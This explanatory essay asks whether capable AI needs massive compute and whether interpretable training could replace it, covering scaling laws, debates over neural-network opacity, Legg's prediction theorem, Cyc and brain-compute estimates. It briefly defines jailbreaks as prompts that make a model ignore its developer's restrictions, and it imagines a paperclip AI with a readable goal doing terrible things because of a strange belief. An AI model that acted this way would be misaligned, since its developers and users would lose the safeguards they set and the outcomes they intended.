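# Whether capable AI needs large-scale compute, and whether interpretable training can take its place

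## Compute, capability and interpretability: the terms of the question

Large language models and most other capable AI systems of the 2020s are neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Developers train the most capable of them with enormous amounts of computation, and nobody, including the developers, can fully explain how the finished systems work inside. Researchers disagree about how closely these two facts are connected. Capability may require that much computation, and opacity may come with it. Or a different kind of training, designed from the start to keep the system understandable, could produce equally capable systems. Part of the disagreement is about terms, since "compute", "interpretable" and "substitute" each have several meanings.

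### How a network learns

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations that use adjustable numbers called parameters. Training begins with random parameters. The training program feeds the network a batch of examples, compares the outputs with the right answers and computes a single number for the error, called the loss. It then works backwards through the arithmetic to find whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, many thousands of times, and no person chooses the final values.

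For a language model, the examples are text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network has to predict each token from those before it. It assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a low probability produces a high loss. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

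The standard design is the transformer. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens' vectors to each token's vector, and a feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the network converts the result into probabilities. Nearly all the parameters are in the tables of numbers that these steps multiply the vectors by. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated their number at about 12 × layers × width², so a transformer with 48 layers and vectors 1,600 numbers wide has roughly 1.5 billion. They also found that, at a fixed parameter count, the loss varied by only a few percent over a wide range of depths and widths.

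### Counting the compute

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication, and training compute is the total number of them that go into training a model. A short rule estimates it:

C = 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 comes from Kaplan and colleagues. When the network processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working backwards to find the adjustments takes about twice as many, another 4N. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The rule leaves out some smaller computations, such as the part of the attention step that grows with the length of the text.

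Frontier runs are millions of times larger than this example. According to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps a database of training runs, the largest known run as of September 2026 is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch also reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP by the rule above.

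Training runs larger than Grok 4's, the largest known, may well exist. In 2022 researchers could still list the parameter and token counts of the largest models side by side. The leading developers no longer disclose their training compute, so outsiders estimate it from passing remarks about cost and from comparison with older models. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a plausible range from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, and labels the estimate "Speculative".

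Developers also need compute to run the finished model, which is called inference. Inference takes about 2N operations per token, so the 1-billion-parameter model above will have used as much compute for inference as it did for training once it has processed 60 billion tokens. A popular product can easily process that many. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers commonly train small models on far more text than would be best for a given training budget, because a small model takes less compute to run.

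Companies also try out ideas at many smaller scales before the run that produces the released model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 compute at a roughly even split between inference and research and development, and most of the 2024 research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public, and Epoch AI found that final runs were the smaller share there too. Even an accurate figure for one training run can therefore be far below what it took to work out how to do that run.

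### What more compute buys

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as parameters, data or compute grow. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers of many sizes and found that, when the model size is well chosen for each compute budget, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11%. At that rate, halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

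Their formula has no floor and so treats the whole of the loss as reducible, which cannot be right in the long run, since text is never perfectly predictable. The form in general use today comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is inherently unpredictable. A/N^a is the penalty for having only N parameters, B/D^b is the penalty for training on only D tokens, and their sum is the reducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the constants to more than 400 training runs. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of those runs from a published plot and found that the reported constants fitted them poorly. One cause, which the original team confirmed, was that the fitting program had stopped too early.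 Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. The values below are calculated from these constants with 20 tokens per parameter, about the ratio that makes best use of a training budget.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Reducible part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 | 0.71 |
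| 1.2 × 10²¹ | 3.2 billion | 63 billion | 2.29 | 0.47 |
| 1.2 × 10²² | 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 | 0.31 |
| 1.2 × 10²³ | 32 billion | 632 billion | 2.03 | 0.21 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the reducible loss, a compute exponent near 0.18. The total loss still falls slowly, by 9%, then 7%, then 5%, because the floor stays fixed. The exponents 0.05 and 0.18 are consistent because the first describes the whole loss and the second only the part above the floor.

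Ability can improve quickly even when loss falls slowly. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their formula by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about a quarter as much text. With the corrected constants, the formula predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher, a difference of little more than 1%. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Loss is an average over every token, including many easy ones, so a small improvement in loss is a poor guide to how much a model improves on a particular task.

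The formula summarises measurements within a range, and its predictions get worse the further the target run lies beyond the runs used to fit it, according to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026). No theory yielded the exponents of modern language models until Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues derived them for the case where data is the bottleneck, in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026). They used two properties of text: how fast the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. Their predictions matched the results of transformers they trained on two datasets, one of simple stories and one of Wikipedia articles. If the result holds more widely, part of the slow return on scale comes from language itself and would affect any similar learner.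 The derivation covers only data, so it doesn't show how much arithmetic a learner must do for each token.

### What "interpretable" can mean

In the strictest sense, a model is interpretable if a person can work through every step from input to output in reasonable time. A short list of rules passes this test. A 1-billion-parameter transformer needs about 2 billion operations for one token, which would take a person about 63 years at one operation a second without sleep. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, an essay on the competing uses of the word, argues that size matters more here than the type of model. A deep decision tree with thousands of branches can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

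In a weaker sense, a model is interpretable if each of its parts has a stated meaning. A branch in a medical decision tree might read "diastolic blood pressure over 150", which a reader can check without keeping the rest of the tree in mind. However, stated meanings can mislead. In the essay's example, a simple model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity. The weight is correctly labelled either way, but a reader who took the positive weight to mean that vaccination raises flu risk would be wrong.

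People also call a model interpretable when they can trace a given output to its causes inside the network. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei gives an example from Anthropic, the AI company he heads. It involves features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally. When someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and Texas together with "capital" activates Austin. The trace explains this answer but may explain little about the next one. People can trace an output without being able to simulate the model and without names for most of its parts.

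All of these can also be divided by timing. Post hoc interpretability means explaining a model that was trained without regard to whether people could explain it. Interpretability by design means training or building a model so that people can understand parts of its computation without reverse-engineering it later. The Dallas trace is post hoc, because researchers had to extract the features from a finished network. This is hard because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Anthropic's researchers found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more.

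Post hoc interpretation doesn't reduce capability, because the developer trains the best model available and studies it afterwards. But a plausible explanation can still differ from what the model computes, much as people's accounts of their own decisions may differ from how they made them. Experiments reduce this risk. When Anthropic's researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is good evidence that the feature's label is accurate. However, researchers must gather such evidence one feature at a time, and most of the network remains unlabelled.

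When a model is designed to be interpretable, the developer knows from the start what certain parts are for, but the design restrictions may reduce the model's capability or increase the compute it needs. This lost capability or extra compute is the interpretability cost. It may be large, small or zero, and measuring it requires a comparison with an ordinary model. The word "interpretable" in a paper's title doesn't establish that a model is interpretable. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* complains that many authors declare their models interpretable without further argument.

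### Three claims and two kinds of substitute

With the terms fixed, the dispute separates into three claims that people often run together.

One claim is that capability needs large compute. Scaling laws support a weaker version of this claim, that more compute lowers the loss at a measurable rate for a given method. They do not support the stronger version, that no method could reach the same capability with much less compute, because every scaling law holds the method fixed. Chinchilla was a better model trained with the same compute budget, mostly because the budget was divided differently between parameters and data.

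Another claim is that compute-heavy training yields opaque systems. The formula C = 6ND doesn't imply this, because it only counts operations, and a legible computation could in principle use as many as an illegible one. Amodei attributes the opacity to how developers make these systems, which, in his colleague Chris Olah's phrase, are "grown more than they are built." Training rewards low loss, not legibility. A person can accept both this explanation and the claim that capability needs large-scale compute, or reject both.

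The remaining claim is that interpretable training can substitute for the usual kind, which can mean two things. The first is that it reaches the same capability with less compute. This is measured by the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times less compute a new method needs to match an old method's result. The second is that it reaches the same capability with the same compute but produces an interpretable model. This is measured by how much capability, if any, the interpretable model loses relative to an ordinary model trained with equal compute. A language model with named internal parts that matched an ordinary model of equal training compute would succeed in the second sense, even though it saved no compute. A more efficient training recipe that produced another black box would save compute without making the model any easier to understand.

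## Whether opacity comes from the training method or from the world being modelled

Language models may be hard to interpret because gradient descent sets billions of parameters that no person chose. But predicting text well also requires much of what people know, and any system that holds that much knowledge might be hard to interpret, however developers built it. If the training method causes the opacity, a different method could remove most of it without losing capability, whereas if the cause is the complexity of the world, an interpretable model may have to leave out some of that knowledge.

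Much of this argument took place between 2022 and 2025 on LessWrong, a web forum where AI safety researchers post and debate essays. The participants relied mainly on thought experiments. A theorem from 2006 and the forty-year history of Cyc, a hand-written AI system, give firmer evidence, though each bears on only part of the question.

### The case against the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, complains that modern AI systems consist of "giant inscrutable matrices". A matrix is a table of numbers, such as the tables that a transformer multiplies its vectors by. In a 2022 tweet, he doubted that humans could secure a system made of billions of such numbers. As Byrnes (2025) points out in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, the tweet's immediate subject was jailbreaks, which are prompts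 that get a model to ignore its developer's restrictions. But the complaint also seems to imply that developers should have looked for a kind of AI they could understand.

One reply to Byrnes turned the complaint into an engineering argument. Engineers who want a complex product to be secure usually restrict how they build it, rather than building it arbitrarily and trying to secure it afterwards. A programmer who works in a formal language and follows strict patterns may find it easy to prove that a program is safe. Proving the same about a compiled program of unknown origin is far harder, and sometimes impossible. For instance, it is easy to write a program that is certain to stop, but for some arbitrary programs nobody can tell whether they ever will. On this view, gradient descent produces programs that are hard to verify in the same way, because it selects for low loss and not for legibility.

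The reply used the Collatz conjecture as an illustration. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Nobody has proved this, and a trained network could easily contain a computation that is just as hard to prove things about. Another participant objected that mathematicians have proved plenty about the Collatz process, and a third added that computers have checked every starting number up to 2⁷¹. Many useful properties may therefore be provable even when one is not. The engineering argument still holds if it is limited to the properties people care about most, such as the absence of a hidden backdoor. But restricting the method only reduces the risk, because programmers leave accidental security holes even in code they wrote themselves.

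The argument also doesn't show that a restricted method could produce anything as capable. One participant sketched a design Yudkowsky might have wanted, in which one module turns sense data into beliefs in a known format, a known rule updates those beliefs, and another module chooses actions, which an explicit formula then scores. Developers could test each module and prove theorems about it. Nobody in the discussion could name a capable general system built this way.

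### How much of the readability is in the labels

Wentworth (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that the alternatives to deep learning may not be readable either. His example is a causal model, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. With suitable probabilities, a program can use the diagram to calculate the probability that it rained, given that the pavement is slippery.

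The diagram looks transparent because of its labels, but the program uses only the arrows and the probabilities. With different labels, the same diagram could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's productivity. Replacing every label with a random string would leave the calculations unchanged, but the reader would no longer know what they describe.

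Wentworth argues that interpretability researchers try to do just this, linking a model's internal parts to things in the world. When they find a neuron that responds reliably to trees and to nothing else, they know what it stands for. A fair comparison would remove the labels from a causal model and ask researchers to work out what each variable stands for. He thinks they would do no better than with a neural network. Labelling a variable "tree" doesn't make it track trees. He also suggests that the success of deep learning is lucky, because an unlabelled network at least makes people's ignorance obvious.

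A researcher in program synthesis, the field of software that writes programs, replied that readable alternatives already exist, such as Deep3, a system that matched the best character-level language models of its day, and a method for approximating a trained model with a decision tree. Another participant answered that a tree approximating GPT-3 would let a reader trace any one answer but not predict what the model would do in a new situation. The researcher thought that tracing an answer was already an advantage over neural networks, and that people could make the same complaint about any large program. The researcher used "interpretable" to mean that a person can follow the steps from input to output, while Wentworth used it to mean that the labels match the world.

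Someone else pointed out that engineers who write a model by hand choose what each symbol stands for and can specify how it connects to the input. Wentworth replied that large hand-written programs are opaque too, because variables often stop matching their names, and many ordinary bugs are mismatches of this kind. But he granted that the problem is much worse in a learned system of the same size, which gives up the claim in his title for systems that people write themselves. His argument still applies to learned systems. Nobody can write by hand a logical model that does everything a large network does, so a program would have to learn the model from data, and the model's symbols would have no labels.

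In a review of Wentworth's essay, Byrnes suggested comparing models by their number of unlabelled parameters. A probabilistic program with 5 parameters is obviously easier to understand than a neural network that needs 5,000 for the same problem, but if the program needs a trillion and the network a quadrillion, people will understand neither. Another reviewer expected the two counts to be similar in general. The program would need far fewer parameters only when people already understood the process, as in some physics experiments, or when the data were so noisy that a simple model captured everything useful in them, and neither is true of human text.

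### The domain as the source of difficulty

In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) imagines some other kind of model that learned from all human text and matched GPT-4's perplexity (the loss expressed as a number of equally likely choices). 1a3orn thinks it obvious that this model would be no simpler inside, because models develop internal representations that suit their data. Image models, for example, build detectors for lines, then curves, then eyes and faces. Language covers more than images do, because people write about things that exist, might exist or couldn't exist. A model that predicts all this well has to represent all of it, whatever its architecture.

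1a3orn adds two arguments against looking for alternatives. One is that every general intelligence known so far has been connectionist, meaning it is made of a huge number of simple, similar units joined together. Animals became smarter by adding more of these units. Engineers spent decades building specialised systems for vision, speech and translation, which neural networks then overtook within a few years. The other is that matrices on a digital computer are the most readable connectionist systems available. A researcher can copy the file and look up any number in it. Brain cells, by contrast, fire at irregular times, and measuring the strength of one connection can be a major project.

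The evidence from animals is weaker than the record of failed engineering projects, because evolution faces limits that engineers don't. A participant in the discussion of *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* compared brains with legs, arguing that animals walk because a living body has to keep its moving parts connected, whereas engineers use wheels. Evolution also works in small steps, so it may never have reached designs that a planner could.

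A more serious objection was that 1a3orn's position contradicts itself. Interpretability researchers hope to turn a network into a simpler, more abstract description, and the objector argued that if such a description exists, engineers could have written it directly without training a network. 1a3orn replied that it may exist even if nobody could ever find it. Many neural networks have an exactly equivalent decision tree, possibly a gigantic one, but an algorithm that learns trees directly might not find it in billions of years. The objector still expected people who understood a domain to need fewer steps than gradient descent, which works without understanding it. That may be right for such domains, but people have no theory of most of what a language model has learned.

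An interpretability researcher agreed with 1a3orn that "inherently interpretable" systems were doomed but disagreed about why. Neural networks have many oddities, such as superposition, which comes partly from how a network stores features and not only from what the features represent. 1a3orn accepted that the essay said too little about these difficulties. Other participants blamed the transformer's design. Its attention steps can move information between many pairs of tokens, and it mixes grammar, facts and reasoning in the same operations. Because nearly everything connects to everything else, researchers struggle to show that one part has no effect on another.

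Another participant combined the two views, suggesting that the subject matter sets a minimum difficulty for understanding a network and that changes to the training algorithm could bring current networks closer to that minimum. On this view, opacity can come from both the world and the method, and how much interpretable training could help depends on how far today's networks are above the minimum. Nobody in the discussion had a measurement of that gap.

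### A legible learner with illegible knowledge

Byrnes approaches the same issue by asking whether the programmers of a legible AI would write "tires are usually black" into its source code. If they did, they would also have to include the tires that aren't black, and the black ones that stop looking black when they get muddy. With every other fact about the world added, the code would be too long for anyone to understand. If they left it out, they would have to write a learning algorithm that discovered the fact. That algorithm might be short and clear, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, which Yudkowsky calls inscrutable.

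Byrnes also argues that a causal diagram with 175 billion unlabelled arrows would be no easier to read than GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. A model with 175,000 parameters might be easier to read, but it could hardly hold what an adult knows, since the average adult knows 20,000 words.

Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of compression. A compression program shortens a file by finding patterns in it. Once it has used every pattern, what remains looks like random noise. Wyeth thinks of understanding as a form of compression, so a system that had learned a lot would look like noise to anyone who couldn't decode it. He suspects that someone could write a fairly short algorithm for intelligence, but that it would then learn and modify itself until nobody could read it.

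He calls this intuitive speculation, and it applies only to the most compact way of storing knowledge. A developer could instead choose a larger, less compressed model in which the patterns were still visible, although it would cost more to train and run.

Several people who replied to Byrnes took a middle position: they would accept that people can't read everything an AI has learned, as long as they could read its learning algorithm and goals. One participant noted that a superhuman system would by definition know things people don't understand, but its goals could be quite simple. Another had hoped for a learning algorithm that stored concepts in a known format, even if it stored a billion of them.

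*Limits to Legibility* uses DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, as an example of a system that is partly legible in this way. AlphaGo searches through possible moves, and a person can read any line of the search as a series of board positions. But the most important part of its reasoning is a neural network's judgement of how promising each position is. The network learned from a huge number of earlier games, and nobody can explain its judgements in the same way.

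Goals also depend on knowledge. A goal of protecting humans needs a concept of a human, and that concept would be in the part nobody can read. If it differed from the ordinary one, the system could follow a readable goal and still do something terrible. A strange belief could have a similar effect. One participant imagined an AI built to make paperclips that becomes convinced it is in a simulation, and that its simulators will make real paperclips if it does as they wish. Present language models don't separate knowledge from decision-making anyway, because training puts both into the same parameters.

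### Whether powerful predictors have to be complex

Wyeth and some of the participants also appealed to a theorem by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg measures the complexity K of a sequence of 0s and 1s as the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. The complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. A predictor learns a sequence if, after some point, it always gets the next symbol right. The theorem is as follows:

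If a predictor p can learn every sequence of complexity n or less, then K(p) > n − c.

Here c is a constant that doesn't depend on n or p. The proof turns any predictor into a program that prints an endless sequence the predictor always gets wrong. At each step, the program runs the predictor to get its prediction for the next symbol, then prints the other symbol. The program consists of the predictor plus a few extra instructions, so its sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n, this sequence must be more complex than n, so the predictor's complexity can't be much less than n.

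One participant took the theorem to mean that predicting a complex sequence always takes an equally complex predictor, and concluded that full interpretability had never been possible. Legg's paper contains a counterexample. A very long random string followed by 0s forever is an extremely complex sequence, but a predictor that always guesses 0 will learn it. The theorem applies only to predictors that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity, and no language model has to do that.

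Complexity also doesn't imply opacity. Legg describes a predictor that comes close to the minimum size. It contains a long number h, the number of programs of up to n bits that would print symbols forever. The predictor runs all programs of up to n bits until h of them have printed enough symbols, picks one whose output agrees with the data so far, and predicts whatever that program prints next. Nearly all of the predictor's complexity is in h, which takes up about n bits. A person can understand what h is for and why the predictor makes a given prediction, even though no general method exists for calculating h. By the definitions in the previous section, a person could trace this predictor's outputs and name its parts but couldn't simulate it by hand.

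Legg also shows that a single short predictor can learn any sequence whose nth symbol a program can produce in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. The sequences that require complex predictors take so long to compute that nobody could generate them in practice, so human text is presumably not among them. But the short predictor tries every program up to the length of its data. After seeing 100 symbols, it would need about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps to predict the next one, more than 10³³ times the number of operations in Grok 4's training. A real system can't do this, so it has to store what it has learned. Legg notes that the theorem still holds if complexity includes running time. This gives some support to the claim that a fast, general predictor will be complex, but the mathematics doesn't imply that people can't read it.

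Legg also proved a result that bears on whether a system can be proved safe. For any consistent set of mathematical axioms, there is a complexity threshold above which nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to a given complexity, even when it does. Legg puts the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms and computer, and concludes that work on very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) likewise found no hope for a computable algorithm that can learn any computable data. These results rule out proofs of complete generality, but a proof that a system has no backdoor is a different goal, which Legg's result doesn't rule out.

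### Cyc as a test of hand-written knowledge

A participant in the 1a3orn discussion imagined a huge team of excellent programmers writing a copy of ChatGPT by hand. Questions about chess would go to a chess engine, and requests for poems would go to a program that checked rhymes and counted syllables. One long list would contain facts such as "penguins live in Antarctica". If someone changed Antarctica to Canada, penguins would appear in the program's poems about Canada. The program would contain as much knowledge as ChatGPT, but every part would be readable. Nobody has built such a program, and the closest existing system is Cyc.

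The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to write down the common sense that people share but rarely state. Lenat (1995) gave the examples that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table isn't a table. Lenat's team wrote such statements in formal logic, and a program called an inference engine combined them to reach conclusions. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls the approach a very classic one that Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognised in principle.

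General rules saved a lot of writing. Stating separately which of 10,000 categories of living things don't overlap would take about 100 million statements such as "no mouse is a moose". One rule could replace them: two categories have no members in common unless one is known to include the other.

Cyc's logic had to be expressive enough for ordinary language. "Every Swede has a king" and "every Swede has a mother" have the same grammar, but all Swedes share one king, not one mother. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) acknowledge that an inference engine runs much too slowly on a logic that can express everything people say in English. They report that Cyc got around this and could reason in a very expressive logic in real time. They say Cyc's main advantage is that a user can see every step behind a conclusion and check where each piece of knowledge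 came from.

Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, estimates that Cyc took about $200 million and 2,000 person-years to build, for a total of about 30 million assertions. That is about 15,000 assertions per person-year, at nearly $7 each. Lenat had predicted that once Cyc knew enough, it would learn by reading and running experiments, so people would no longer have to write everything down. He repeatedly announced that this was close, but it never happened.

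Cyc found practical uses. In 2016 a company called Lucid was selling access to it. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could ask for patients who had bacteria after a particular heart operation, and the system was supposed to find them and explain its choices step by step. But developers had to add new medical knowledge and a new interface, and the result was closer to a specialised database with good explanations than to general intelligence.

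Several things probably held Cyc back. Its developers were secretive and didn't enter it in public benchmarks. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that its closed design may be why so few AI researchers took up its ideas. The approach itself was also a problem, because most common sense is true only by default. Lenat and Marcus note that even "each person has a biological mother" must have had an exception somewhere, or the chain of mothers would have no beginning. Cyc could retract a default and weigh arguments for and against a conclusion, but people had to supply the rules. A neural network learns from examples how much weight to give thousands of weak clues, and developers can improve it by adding data and compute instead of staff.

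Cyc's record supports Byrnes on one point, since thousands of person-years of hand-written facts didn't come close to what a language model learns from text. Byrnes's claim that such a system would become inscrutable is less clearly right. Nobody could keep all 30 million assertions in mind, but a user could still read any one of them and follow any chain of reasoning. Cyc failed more because it wasn't capable enough than because it was hard to read. Its record is also little evidence about systems that learn their own knowledge and store it in a readable form, because Cyc never learned to do that. By 2023 Lenat himself, writing with Marcus, thought that a trustworthy general AI would have to combine Cyc's approach with that of language models.

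### What each view predicts

1a3orn asked opponents for predictions and predicted with high confidence that any model that reaches the perplexity of transformers will "present great initial interpretive difficulty." A single model that reached that perplexity and was easy to interpret from the start would refute this. One opponent predicted that if researchers had abandoned neural networks, hand-designed AI would also have worked, but more slowly. Nobody can test that prediction because researchers kept working on neural networks.

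Another way to separate the two explanations is to train a very small network on a task that people understand completely. If opacity comes from the world, researchers should be able to explain the network almost fully, because the task gives it so little to learn. If much of the opacity comes from gradient descent, even a tiny network could be hard to explain. 1a3orn cites early cases in which researchers worked out how small networks had solved simple problems. Failures to explain networks trained on equally simple tasks would show that the world isn't the only cause, but they wouldn't refute 1a3orn's prediction, which is about models of all human text.

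Researchers can also restrict how a large network is built, for example by removing most of its connections, and compare it with an ordinary network of equal capability. If opacity comes mainly from the training method, the restricted network should be much easier to understand, with only a modest loss of capability or increase in compute. People who think opacity comes from the domain expect the restricted network to perform worse, need far more compute, or move the complexity into parts that the restriction doesn't cover. Researchers have to measure both the capability lost and the share of the computation they still can't explain to tell these outcomes apart.

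Finally, developers can decide in advance what some of a network's parts will represent. A participant in the *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* discussion suggested this in 2023, giving as examples one dimension for how dog-like something is and another for how cat-like it is. Wentworth's warning about labels applies here, because a part named "dog" may respond to something else. Researchers can test this by turning that part up or down, as Anthropic's researchers did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and checking whether dogs appear in or disappear from the output.

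## The human brain as evidence about how much compute intelligence needs

The human brain is a general intelligence that already exists, whereas Yudkowsky, Byrnes and Wentworth were arguing about systems that people have built or might build. The brain runs on about 20 watts. If it also performs a modest amount of computation, then general intelligence doesn't inherently need large-scale compute, and today's training runs are large because of the methods developers use. This helps engineers only if the brain's computation really is modest and people can find a method about as efficient as the brain's. Researchers have rough estimates of how much computation the brain performs, but little evidence about whether people can find such a method.

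### Estimating the brain's operations per second

The brain doesn't do floating-point arithmetic, so the question is how many FLOP per second a computer would need to do the same tasks equally well. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating this number.

His main method counts the signals that pass between neurons. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, which connect at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ junctions called synapses. When a neuron fires, it sends a spike of voltage to its synapses, and at each one the spike pushes the next neuron's voltage up or down. Carlsmith multiplied the number of synapses by how often a spike reaches each one, and by the arithmetic it takes to model the effect:

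(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP per spike) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

Many earlier estimates assumed about 100 spikes per second. Carlsmith thinks this is far too high, partly because Lennie calculated in 2003 that even 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. In the simplest model, a spike's effect is a single addition of the synapse's strength to the next neuron's voltage. The upper figure of 100 FLOP covers a more detailed model, in which the effect changes over about 20 milliseconds, with some margin.

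A computer would also have to work out when each neuron fires. A simple neuron model needs 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP per second, and a classic, more realistic one needs about a million. For 100 billion neurons, that comes to roughly 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, so including it doesn't push the total far outside the range.

The other methods are cruder. One starts with the compute needed to imitate a part of the brain that engineers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales it up by size. Moravec got about 10¹⁴ calculations per second this way in 1988. Another compares how fast brains and computers move information, and gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second. A third uses the minimum energy that physics requires for an irreversible operation, which limits a 20-watt brain to about 10²² such operations per second.

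Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, and he puts the chance that they require more than 10²¹ at under 10%. He calls the figures back-of-the-envelope calculations, and he suspects that the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned towards low numbers. Some researchers have published far higher estimates, such as 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP per second to simulate the brain's molecules in real time, but a computer may not need to copy every molecule to do what a brain does. All of Carlsmith's estimates assume that someone has the right software, which he says may be very hard to create.

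### The computation in one lifetime

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used Carlsmith's central figure to estimate how much computation a brain performs while a person grows up. She took a billion seconds, about 32 years, as the time from infancy to peak productivity:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Carlsmith's full range puts the estimate between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4's training run, the largest known, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 500 times the central estimate and five times the top of the range. GPT-3 used about a third of the central estimate in 2020 but was far less capable than an adult. So if Carlsmith is roughly right, brains learn more from each operation than language models do, or they start with something the models lack, or both.

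Cotra was forecasting transformative AI, which she expected to raise the world's economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%, and estimating how much compute it would take to train with the methods of 2020. If the brain's lifetime total was the right starting point, she thought training would probably take about 1,000 times as much, or 10²⁷ FLOP. Models were already training on far more data than a person encounters. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would take a human about 100 lifetimes to read. Human-made devices also tend to cost much more to produce than their natural counterparts, by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000 in the comparisons she used.

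Cotra was sceptical even of the larger figure, arguing that if so little compute were enough, some company would probably have paid for it already. Grok 4's training run has since come within a factor of two of 10²⁷, with better training methods than those of 2020, and annual economic growth is still far below 30%. This is fairly weak evidence against the lifetime estimate, because Cotra treated 10²⁷ as the midpoint of a very wide distribution.

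### Whether evolution belongs in the bill

Cotra suggests that babies may be born with an intuitive grasp of faces, object boundaries and how languages work. Evolution produced this head start and the brain's way of learning, but the estimate of the compute a brain uses over a lifetime leaves out evolution's search.

Cotra's second sum includes it. Animals with neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Most of the animals alive at any moment have been tiny, so she treated the average ancestor as a nematode worm that performs 10⁴ FLOP per second, and assumed a population of 10²¹:

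10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

This is 200 trillion times Grok 4's training compute. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* checks the estimate using thermodynamics. Its upper bounds, based on the energy animals use, are only slightly lower, at 2 × 10⁴⁰ to 6 × 10⁴⁰.

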